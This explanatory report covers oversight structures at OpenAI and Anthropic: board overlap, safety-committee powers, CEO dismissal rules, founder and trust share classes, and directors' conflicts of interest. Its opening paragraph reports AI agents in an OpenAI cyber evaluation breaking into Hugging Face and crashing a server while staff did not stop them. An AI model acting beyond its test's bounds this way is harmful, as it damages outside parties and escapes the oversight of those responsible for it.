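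The break-in at Hugging Face tested the committee's oversight more severely, and it happened before any release. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity by AI agents with one of the company's own tests, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It discovered that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could have demanded better monitoring if anyone had told it about the warning signs. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone did. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation.

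The committee's members are part-time directors. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, who had campaigned against the original plan, called it "a big failure mode" if four volunteers had to do the work alone. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to reasonable help from the company's staff, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Those staff know the models well, but they would be checking their own employer.

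### Who sits on which board

Nine of the Foundation's eleven known directors also sit on the company's board. The table combines OpenAI's list with the appointments announced in 2026.

| Foundation director | Background | Votes on the company's board | Safety and Security Committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Technology executive | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | No |
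| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora | Yes | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the US National Security Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes | No |
| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive | Yes | Yes |
| David Vélez | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | Yes | No |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Yes | No |
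| Zico Kolter | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University | No, observer | Yes, chair |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | No, observer | Yes |

OpenAI says the two boards overlap because separate boards would fragment its governance. The overlap lets the Foundation's directors attend the company's board meetings, so they don't have to learn about the business mainly from Altman, as their predecessors did in 2023. But most of the directors who would have to correct the company's board also sit on it.

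Kolter's position is meant to reduce this problem. He may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings, and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. He has no vote on the company's board and no duty to its shareholders. When Kolter joined the nonprofit's board in 2024, he and Altman were both on the safety committee, according to OpenAI. Altman has since left the committee.

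Christiano joined in September 2026 on similar terms, as a Foundation director, committee member and non-voting observer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that job. The government therefore loses some of his expertise.

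Christiano was appointed about a month before Delaware's deadline. The state required at least two Foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year, and he and Kolter meet that condition. Under California's slightly different wording, one "current" director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. Read strictly, that meant moving an existing director off the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the two boards. Adding Christiano left the overlap at nine people.

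The memorandum also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Vélez and Vince run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer provides part of it.

Altman has one vote on each board and none of the Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. The press reported at the time that he received no shares in the restructuring. OpenAI would have to disclose his holding in a prospectus, but it has not published one. His influence therefore does not come from a block of votes like Zuckerberg's or Musk's.

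### What Musk's lawsuit left in place

Elon Musk sued to change who controls OpenAI. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching the nonprofit's charitable trust and turning a charity into a business for their own enrichment. He dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, leaving claims of breach of trust and unjust enrichment.

Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also sought up to $180 billion from the for-profit business for the nonprofit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). OpenAI responded that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

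The jury decided against Musk on 18 May 2026, so Altman kept his job, and the Foundation kept both its stake and its appointment rights. OpenAI is still bound by its promises to the attorneys general, which California can enforce in a San Francisco court. The trial also produced evidence about the new structure, including a rule that makes Altman harder to dismiss and Kolter's account of the committee.

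### Dismissing the chief executive today

Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. In 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) reports the two-thirds rule based on an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk.

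Eight of the company's nine voting directors are not employees. Removing Altman would take six of their votes, so three could block it. Schizer wrote that Altman needed two allies, but the board was smaller then.

If the Foundation still decides by simple majority, six of its eleven directors could get around this rule by voting to change the company's board. If Kolter and Christiano were among the six, they would need only four of the eight outside directors who sit on both boards, instead of the six needed to vote directly to dismiss Altman. The Foundation could then replace two of the four outside directors who still supported him. If both new directors favoured dismissal, the company's board would have the six votes it needed, with two against.

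The Foundation could probably move quickly to replace directors and remove a chief executive. California's 21-day notice covers changes to the Foundation's rights, not the use of them. But Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include replacing directors for this purpose.

The directors' reasons for dismissing Altman would matter too. The WilmerHale review attributed his 2023 dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. If the company's directors dismissed him for similar reasons today, they might have to weigh the cost to shareholders, since the mission takes priority only on safety and security. As Foundation directors, the same people owe their duties to the mission and its beneficiaries, so they could make the same decision with less legal risk in that role.

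The directors would need evidence before any vote, and they are better placed to get and understand it than the 2023 board was. Kolter and Christiano understand the technology and are entitled to the safety information that goes to the company's board. But they still depend on what management reports to that board, and as of September the Foundation had no chief executive or oversight staff who could investigate quietly.

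Then the directors would have to keep the decision in place under much greater financial pressure than in 2023. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. If Altman's dismissal cut the company's value by a quarter, the Foundation would lose about $50 billion, twice what it has pledged to health research and protecting society against AI risks. The 2023 directors were mostly risking other people's money, but today's directors would also be risking the charity's, and could honestly believe that protecting it serves the mission.

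Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion at the restructuring, so hiring away OpenAI's staff would damage its own investment far more than it would have in 2023. But Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology into the 2030s and is allowed to develop AGI independently, so it could continue operating if OpenAI collapsed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft would want to know whether OpenAI could still pay for them under a new chief executive.

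The employees remain the hardest part to predict. There are now thousands of them, many with valuable shares, but by late 2026 many also doubted that the company's strongest models were safe to release. They can still act together against their leaders. In October 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) described a dispute that staff won against the company's president. A board that dismissed Altman over safety, and explained why, might find more support among employees than its predecessor did. If it again gave only one vague sentence of explanation, it would probably lose.

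Dismissing Altman is therefore legally possible, but harder than in 2023 if the company's directors act alone. If the Foundation were determined to remove him, it could get the votes more easily than it could win the loyalty of the people who build the models.

### Too free or too timid

Critics disagree about how this structure is likely to fail. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that directors who can override investors may damage both the company and their own cause (reported in Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

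Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried thinks OpenAI's board made the same mistake when it fired Altman in 2023, since he returned and the directors most worried about safety left.

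Fried told Gioino that the current directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023. He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but thinks a structure has to work for decades, under successors nobody can predict. He seems to underrate the shareholders' power to remove a third of the board each year and the bylaw protecting the chief executive. He also oversimplified in saying that Altman selected the current board, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and the outgoing directors formally appointed Taylor.

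Most other critics fear that the directors will do too little. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But with so many directors on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that OpenAI has to publish very little, which makes its governance hard to judge. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

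Not For Private Gain also raises the possibility that, if most Foundation directors are loyal to the company first, their special shares mainly protect them and management from large investors. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such voting powers partly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk.

In response, California Attorney General Rob Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said her office was not shy about going to court. Their threat carries some weight because they can act against Foundation directors who neglect their duties, even if no shareholder complains. It is a weaker check on a particular release, since an attorney general would usually learn of a bad decision after the committee had made it.

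Fried's and Aprill's worries are compatible, because the law gives the Foundation's directors a lot of freedom that their position gives them many reasons not to use. Aprill's worry seems more pressing for the next few years, given who the directors are and how much the Foundation's stake is worth.

### What a stock market listing would change

Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would most likely go public because it needed so much capital. The company has since filed to do so, and by September 2026 press reports pointed to a listing in 2027 or sooner.

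Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its Class N rights after a listing and that the safety committee's contract will remain in force. The memorandum leaves any decision to give up the Class N stock to the Foundation's board. If investors refuse to pay a reasonable price, Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement.

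A listing could also make the Foundation more independent. Its control depends on Class N stock and not on the size of its stake, so it could sell ordinary shares, invest the money elsewhere and still appoint every director. It would then have less to lose from a dispute with the chief executive. But selling shares would also make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the Foundation's share of the votes fell from 26% to 10%, they would need about 74% of their votes to do so instead of 90%.

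If OpenAI went public, more shareholders could also sue to enforce the directors' duties to the public. While the company is private, such a lawsuit requires a 2% stake, which was worth about $10 billion at the restructuring. After a listing, the threshold would be $2 million.

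## Anthropic's founders' share and its trust

Anthropic's co-founders can outvote all its other shareholders combined, but trustees who own no Anthropic stock choose most of its directors, much as the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board. The founders got their extra votes when the company listed in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the trustees have had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February.

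### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at an offer price of $83, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The public could buy only Class A shares, one of the five classes described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

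| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes | None |
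| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Full |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Anthropic's Class N shares carry no general voting rights, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, which let the Foundation appoint directors. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, and neither stake gives its owner a say in general votes. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering, all of it Class N. Their influence comes from contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on their financing. If a partner sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares, which the buyer can vote.

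Class E shares give staff a formal vote, which they lack at most AI developers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from documents filed with the prospectus, that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a rival. OpenAI's employees had power over their board in 2023 because they could all move to Microsoft. Anthropic's employees could vote against the board without threatening to leave, but they would lose their votes if they left for a rival.

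### One share with a majority of the votes

The founders' company belongs to seven people who started Anthropic: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Chris Olah, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish. Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic justified the change by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

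Anthropic's Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote, however many shares the company sells. By contrast, a founder with ten votes per share, like Mark Zuckerberg, loses some control whenever the company issues new voting shares or the founder sells old ones. Lichtenberg points out that an Anthropic co-founder could give away 98% of their holding and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company and keep their majority of the vote.

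The closest precedent is Palantir, the data analysis company that listed in 2020. Its three founders, Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen, also have a Class F, whose votes rise or fall to bring the founders' combined total to 49.999999%. They keep these votes as long as they together own at least 100 million shares, which was about 6% of the company at its listing. Anthropic's founders keep theirs only if enough of them stay at the company. Palantir has no trust, so its founders' votes count in the election of every director.

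At the offer price, each of Anthropic's seven founders owned about $20 billion of Class A shares, and together they sold only 23.65 million shares in the offering. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. That would cut the group's stake from about 10% of the company's roughly 16.9 billion shares to about 2%, and widen the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity from 40 percentage points to 48.

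The founders' Class A shares carry votes in addition to the 50.1%. If Amazon's and Google's stakes are entirely Class N, at least a third of Anthropic's stock has no vote, and the founders own about 15% of the stock that does. Their share of general votes would then be at least 57%. Giving shares away might not reduce that share by much. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei already votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, and the founders could make similar arrangements with the charities that receive their gifts.

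By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, a group that owns 2% of a company gains from a decision worth $1 billion to the group unless that decision costs the company more than $50 billion. Likewise, if the founders shelved a model and the company lost $50 billion as a result, they would bear only $1 billion of the loss. The gifts would remove much of the founders' financial pressure to release a model, and much of their financial penalty for a reckless choice that lowered the company's value.

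### Who controls the founders' share as founders leave

A majority of the remaining founders decides how the Class F share is voted. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Public shareholders and the founders, voting their own Class A shares, would then decide the question.

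Fewer people are needed to control the founders' share as founders leave. The table assumes that each remaining founder still owns 240 million shares, or 48 million after the gifts.

| Founders remaining | Founders who must agree | Their combined stake now | Their combined stake after the gifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or 6 | 4 | About 5.7% | About 1.1% |
| 5 or 4 | 3 | About 4.3% | About 0.9% |
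| 3 | 2 | About 2.8% | About 0.6% |

Two people could therefore end up directing a majority of the general votes at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A group of seven has some chance of catching one member's mistake, at least when they don't all make the same mistakes. The rules let that protection weaken as the group shrinks, without reducing the group's voting power.

The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. To estimate when that might happen, suppose that each founder has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that a particular founder is still there after t years is p = 0.95ᵗ, or 60% after ten years and 36% after twenty. The chance that at most two of the seven are left is

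(1 − p)⁷ + 7p(1 − p)⁶ + 21p²(1 − p)⁵

The chance that the share ends is about 10% within ten years and 51% within twenty. If each founder's yearly chance of leaving is 10% instead, the chance that the share ends within ten years is 54%.

The 5% is only a guess. The true figure may be lower, since all seven founders were still at Anthropic more than five years after they started it, which would happen only about one time in six at 5%. It may also be higher, because the founders are now rich enough to leave and can sell their shares much more easily. Their departures may not be independent. The seven left OpenAI around the same time, and a serious quarrel at Anthropic could drive out several at once, in which case a model that assumes independence would understate the chance of an early end.

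When Class F ends, Anthropic's board will divide into three similarly sized groups of directors with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Public shareholders would gain control of general votes, but they would need several annual meetings to replace all the directors they elect, and the trust would keep its board majority. The sunset clause therefore gives investors much less than a typical one does, and mostly removes the founders as a counterweight to the trust.

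### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic created the Class T shares when it raised money in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to adapt ordinary corporate governance to the risks and opportunities of very powerful AI. An ordinary board answers to shareholders, who may want the company to take risks that fall on other people. The trustees were to have no financial stake, and their power was to grow gradually, from electing one of five directors to electing three. The board now has seven seats.

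The New York Times Company has used a related structure for decades. A family trust controls the class of shares that elects about 70% of the directors, which protects the newspaper from a takeover. The family owns a valuable stake in the paper, whereas Anthropic's trustees, according to Anthropic (2026), hold no equity and are independent of the company's management and investors.

The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.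 They must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, so she has a chance to object but apparently can't veto the appointment.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The backgrounds of the four trustees support this view. They know a lot about running institutions and handling crises, but none made a career in AI safety, which Anthropic names as one of the fields the trustees should cover. OpenAI's Foundation has Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who could judge a technical safety argument for themselves. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees but left the trust in 2024.

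Press reports have disagreed over whether the trust elects three or four of the seven directors. The final prospectus gives the trust four seats, though it needs an additional approval to fill one of them. Reports of three probably counted only the filled seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three trust-appointed directors in early October, along with two elected by common shareholders and one elected by investors. The trust's appointees were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

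The vacancy matters more than the disagreement over numbers. Narasimhan joined the board in mid-April, so by that count the trust's directors were a majority of the sitting board for at most seven weeks in the spring. For several months after that, the trust, Anthropic's best-known safeguard, had a majority of the seats on paper but only three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have kept their majority by filling the vacant seat.

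The trust's other powers are limited. Popular AI notes that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They do not approve models, and their published role includes nothing like the right of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the magazine Bilanz, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which is fair if it means through the directors the trust elects. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance warning of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops. Such a warning is useful only if the trust's directors are willing and numerous enough to intervene.

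Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both owe their seats to the trust, so it has some influence over the directors who examine safety most closely. But they must weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, as directors of public benefit corporations generally do, whereas OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety questions.

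### Who can overrule the trustees

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree to an amendment with the shareholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and developed more powerful technology.

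Listing the company changed who could plausibly assemble such a majority. Investors other than the founders now have less than half of the general votes, so they can't reach a supermajority of those votes on their own. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, that power has moved to them from the investors.

This protects the trust from investors who want faster releases, the danger that worried most people in 2023. It gives the trust much less protection from the founders, whose judgement the trust is also supposed to check. Employees who own valuable stock and admire the founders may not be a demanding second approver, but they are better than none, since the founders have to persuade hundreds or thousands of people who know the company's models and can read the trustees' objections.

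The founders' majority does not let them amend the charter on their own. Under Delaware law, the board must propose a charter amendment or a merger before shareholders can vote on it. The trust's four directors can therefore refuse to propose a change the founders want, and the founders can vote down a change those directors propose. Neither side needs the public's support to block the other.

### Is the trust powerless?

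In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (AI Lab Watch), Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitored AI companies' safety promises, argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked. Shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not published the details. The company nevertheless cited the trust as a reason to believe Anthropic would put safety ahead of profit.

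His argument applies even if shareholders never use their power, because trustees who know that investors can abolish the trust might avoid any decision that would provoke them. Outsiders can't tell whether trustees haven't acted because the company behaves well or because they are afraid to.

The designers defended the shareholders' override as a "failsafe" against the trustees. Trustees own nothing in the company, and only they choose their successors. If they became foolish or were captured by an outside interest, shareholders would need a way to stop them. The conflict over Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors also chose their own successors, shows that this fear is reasonable. The designers also called the trust a "modest experiment", which makes the override easier to excuse.

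Both arguments depend on how large a majority of shareholders is needed to abolish the trust. If 55% were enough, the trust would be little more than an advisory panel, but if it took 95%, the trust would be nearly permanent. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that there was a threshold and that it would rise, but not what it was. Stein-Perlman was right that nobody outside the company could tell how strong the trust was.

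Later documents settled much of this. The charter in force in September 2026 had no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes, so loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement. The next month, Anthropic published that agreement and the agreement among the founders as exhibits to its prospectus. The trust also received the right to elect a majority of the board, which had only been promised in 2023.

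The documents do not resolve Stein-Perlman's more practical complaint. There is still no public example of the trust, or the directors it elected, forcing Anthropic to do something its founders opposed. The trust may have quietly prevented bad decisions. The long board vacancy is some evidence against that, because trustees who expected to need their majority would probably have hurried to restore it.

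In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed the filing with Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita as an experiment in corporate governance. Tallarita and Lucian Bebchuk had argued in 2020 that allowing directors to consider other people's interests does little for those people, because directors still depend on shareholders for their seats and on the share price for much of their pay. By that standard, Anthropic has gone further than most public benefit corporations, since people with no stake in the company chose four of its directors. Those directors' pay might still tie them to shareholders' interests if it comes partly in stock, as it does at most listed companies.

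### If the chief executive died

If Dario Amodei died, the board would choose his successor, and the trust would have more influence than at almost any other time. Six directors would remain. If all the trust's seats were filled, its four directors would outnumber the other two and could appoint anyone they agreed on, without first having to remove a chief executive or persuade staff to give up a leader they wanted to keep.

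Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair, would be an obvious choice for interim chief executive. The founders could also fill Dario Amodei's board seat, by the next election at the latest, because it is one of the three seats that general votes decide. But they could not install a chief executive whom the trust's directors all opposed.

If Dario Amodei died, the founders' company would continue with six members, and its share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. His heirs would presumably inherit his Class A shares but not his place in the founders' company. This is an advantage over Meta and SpaceX, where the extra votes can pass to the controller's family. But the six founders could split three to three, and the public's votes would then decide the matter.

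The rules determine who would choose a new chief executive, but they cannot guarantee a candidate whom staff trust to decide whether a model is safe. Nvidia's board had no trouble with votes in November 2026 but had no successor ready.

### If the trust's directors wanted to dismiss him

Four of the seven directors could dismiss Dario Amodei under the ordinary rule. If he, his sister and the third director elected by general votes opposed it, all four of the trust's directors would have to agree, so a single doubtful one would be enough to block it. If each independently had an 80% chance of supporting a dismissal, there would be a 41% chance that all four did. Directors talk to each other, so the real odds would depend on how well they had prepared.

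If one of the trust's four seats were empty, the directors it chose could not win a vote unless another director joined them or Amodei had to abstain because the vote was about him. They would first ask the trustees to fill the seat. One of the four seats requires additional approval, and whoever gives that approval could then have a lot of power, because without it the trust can be sure of only three directors of its own choosing.

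If the vote succeeded, the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors, because those seats are outside the general vote. They could ask employees to help them overrule the trust, and OpenAI's experience suggests that many would listen. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote in 2023, and their letter worked only because the directors believed they might leave. At Anthropic, a similar revolt could have legal force whether or not employees were willing to quit.

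The trust's chances would therefore depend heavily on the reason for the dismissal. A vague complaint about trust or candour would probably fail, as it did at OpenAI. If the directors could show that Amodei had pushed through a dangerous release, they might keep enough staff on their side, especially since many employees at both companies reportedly doubted in November 2026 that their strongest models were safe to release. The directors would need to make that case to employees within days, but unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, they could at least predict who would vote on it.

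### If the founders split four to three

If the seven founders split four to three, the four would decide how the founders' share casts all of its votes, so there would be no deadlock. The other three could vote against it only with their own Class A shares. Even if every other Class A shareholder backed the three, the four would win with about 54% of the votes, because their own Class A shares would add to the 50.1% held by the founders' share.

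The four winning founders could replace the three directors elected by general vote, who include Dario and Daniela Amodei. They could dismiss Dario as chief executive only through the board, but with three new directors on their side, they would need the support of just one of the trust's four directors, even if the other three supported him.

The Amodeis would need only two more founders to prevent this, and people who started a company together, two of them siblings, are unlikely to divide at random. But the rule gives Anthropic's chief executive, unlike Zuckerberg or Musk, a reason to keep at least three other founders content. Class A shareholders would decide a contested vote only if the founders split evenly, as they could if one of the seven had already left and the rest divided three to three.

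## Personal ties and shared finances

Daniela Amodei chairs Anthropic's board, which can dismiss her brother Dario as chief executive. Her vote counts the same as any other director's, and she has a legal duty to cast it for the company's benefit, but nobody would expect her to approach the question as a stranger would. Family relationships, friendships and shared investments can affect whom a company invites onto its board, who hears about a problem first, and who would lose money by objecting, even though they don't appear in its charter.

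### Directors who know the chief executive

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, tested whether the usual definition of an independent director misses social ties. They studied the Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005 and checked whether directors shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry with the chief executive. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent. Taking social ties into account as well reduced the figure to 62%.

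In 2000, ten of the 13 directors of the healthcare company Cardinal Health passed the usual test of independence, but only five still counted as independent once social ties were included. One of the other five came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

Boards that were independent only in the usual sense made no significant difference to pay. Where boards were also socially independent, chief executives earned $3.3 million a year less on average, in a sample whose average pay was $12.8 million, and their jobs depended more on results. The extra pay under friendlier boards was followed by worse performance, which would not be explained by the possibility that complex companies need both a friendlier board and a more expensive chief executive.

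A struggling company might also appoint the chief executive's friends because it needs their help, which would make ties look harmful even if they are not. *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (Fracassi and Tate, 2012) addresses this problem by examining what happened when directors died or retired, since these departures usually have little to do with recent results. The data cover 2,083 American companies from 2000 to 2007. Directors count as connected if they had worked or studied with the chief executive elsewhere, or belonged to the same club or charity.

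After a connected director left, the company's market value relative to its assets rose by about 7% more than after an unconnected one left. That estimate is only weakly significant statistically, and directors can choose when they retire, unlike when they die. The evidence from takeovers was clearer. Companies with many connected directors lost their shareholders an average of $473 million per bid, $354 million more than other companies did.

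Fracassi and Tate found the damage mainly at companies whose shareholders had weak rights, although the difference from other companies was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, a friendly board would matter more at Meta or SpaceX, where outside shareholders cannot replace the directors.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) classified directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office, because the chief executive probably had some say in choosing them. This measure requires no information about friendships. Outsiders often can't check directly whether the chief executive influenced the choice, since most American companies never disclose who suggested a new director.

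In a sample of listed American companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 47% of directors were co-opted, meaning they joined the board after the chief executive took office. When that share rose by one standard deviation, the link between poor results and the chief executive's dismissal weakened by about two-thirds. Chief executives' pay and company capital spending also rose. The proportion of formally independent directors explained very little, and the independent directors who monitored best were those already on the board when the chief executive arrived.

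Coles and colleagues treated every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, a crude assumption. Their test of cause and effect was better. It used new stock exchange rules from 2002 that required some companies to add independent directors. These directors necessarily joined under the sitting chief executive, so the rules increased co-option for reasons unrelated to results, and the findings mostly held. The rules were meant to strengthen boards, but some of the directors they added were less likely to challenge the chief executive.

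By this measure, seven of the nine voting directors of OpenAI's business are co-opted. Only Altman and Adam D'Angelo joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019. At Meta, 11 of 12 directors are co-opted, and at Anthropic four of six were in October 2026. The measure works poorly for founders, because almost every director joins after the founder does. It can also mislead about who chose the directors. The trust elected three of Anthropic's four co-opted directors, and Altman was not on OpenAI's board when it chose Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman in March 2024.

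Directors who arrive later can also be demanding. ThePrint's *OpenAI has just the right person to curb its wild spending* (2026) described Desmond-Hellmann and the chair, Bret Taylor, as pressing Altman on spending and slowing growth. This is some evidence against assuming that he controls the board, though questioning a budget takes much less courage than dismissing a chief executive whom the staff once brought back.

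### Altman's investments

Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, and some of them have since made deals with OpenAI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). He built the portfolio while at Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups. He has pledged some of these shares as collateral for a line of credit, which he has used to make more investments.

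Court disclosures put Sam Altman's holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, GeekWire reported. Most of that is his stake of about one third in Helion, a company trying to generate and sell electricity from nuclear fusion. The stake was worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025. Altman chaired Helion's board from 2015 until March 2026. During that time he also worked to secure energy and computing power for OpenAI, which he testified took up "a huge percentage" of his time there.

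Suppose that a chief executive owns a fraction a of a supplier and a fraction f of their own company. If the company overpays the supplier by X, the chief executive gains aX as an owner of the supplier and loses fX as an owner of the company, so the net gain is

(a − f)X

Bloomberg Government reported that Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator. With his share of OpenAI close to zero, he would gain roughly 33 cents for every dollar that OpenAI overpaid Helion. If he owned 10% of OpenAI, the gain would fall to 23 cents. His lack of shares therefore makes this conflict worse, though it is often taken as reassurance that he isn't running OpenAI for the money.

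An OpenAI investment in Helion could have been worth far more to Altman than an overpriced contract. The House Oversight Committee (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote to Altman about his proposal that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value, and his stake at more than $11 billion on paper. Some employees were uneasy about the proposal but stayed out of the online channel set up to discuss it because they worried that their comments might end up in court.

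None of this proves that Altman made a decision for his own benefit. He testified that OpenAI has never bought power from Helion, and that a 2024 agreement only gave it the opportunity to do so later. Microsoft, which has its own experts, has separately agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant.

### How companies handle conflicts of interest

An executive or director with a personal interest in a deal should first disclose it to the board and then stay out of the decision. Directors with no personal interest review the terms, often through the audit committee, and ask whether the company would accept them from a stranger. A company listed in the United States must also publicly disclose most transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a close relative has a material interest.

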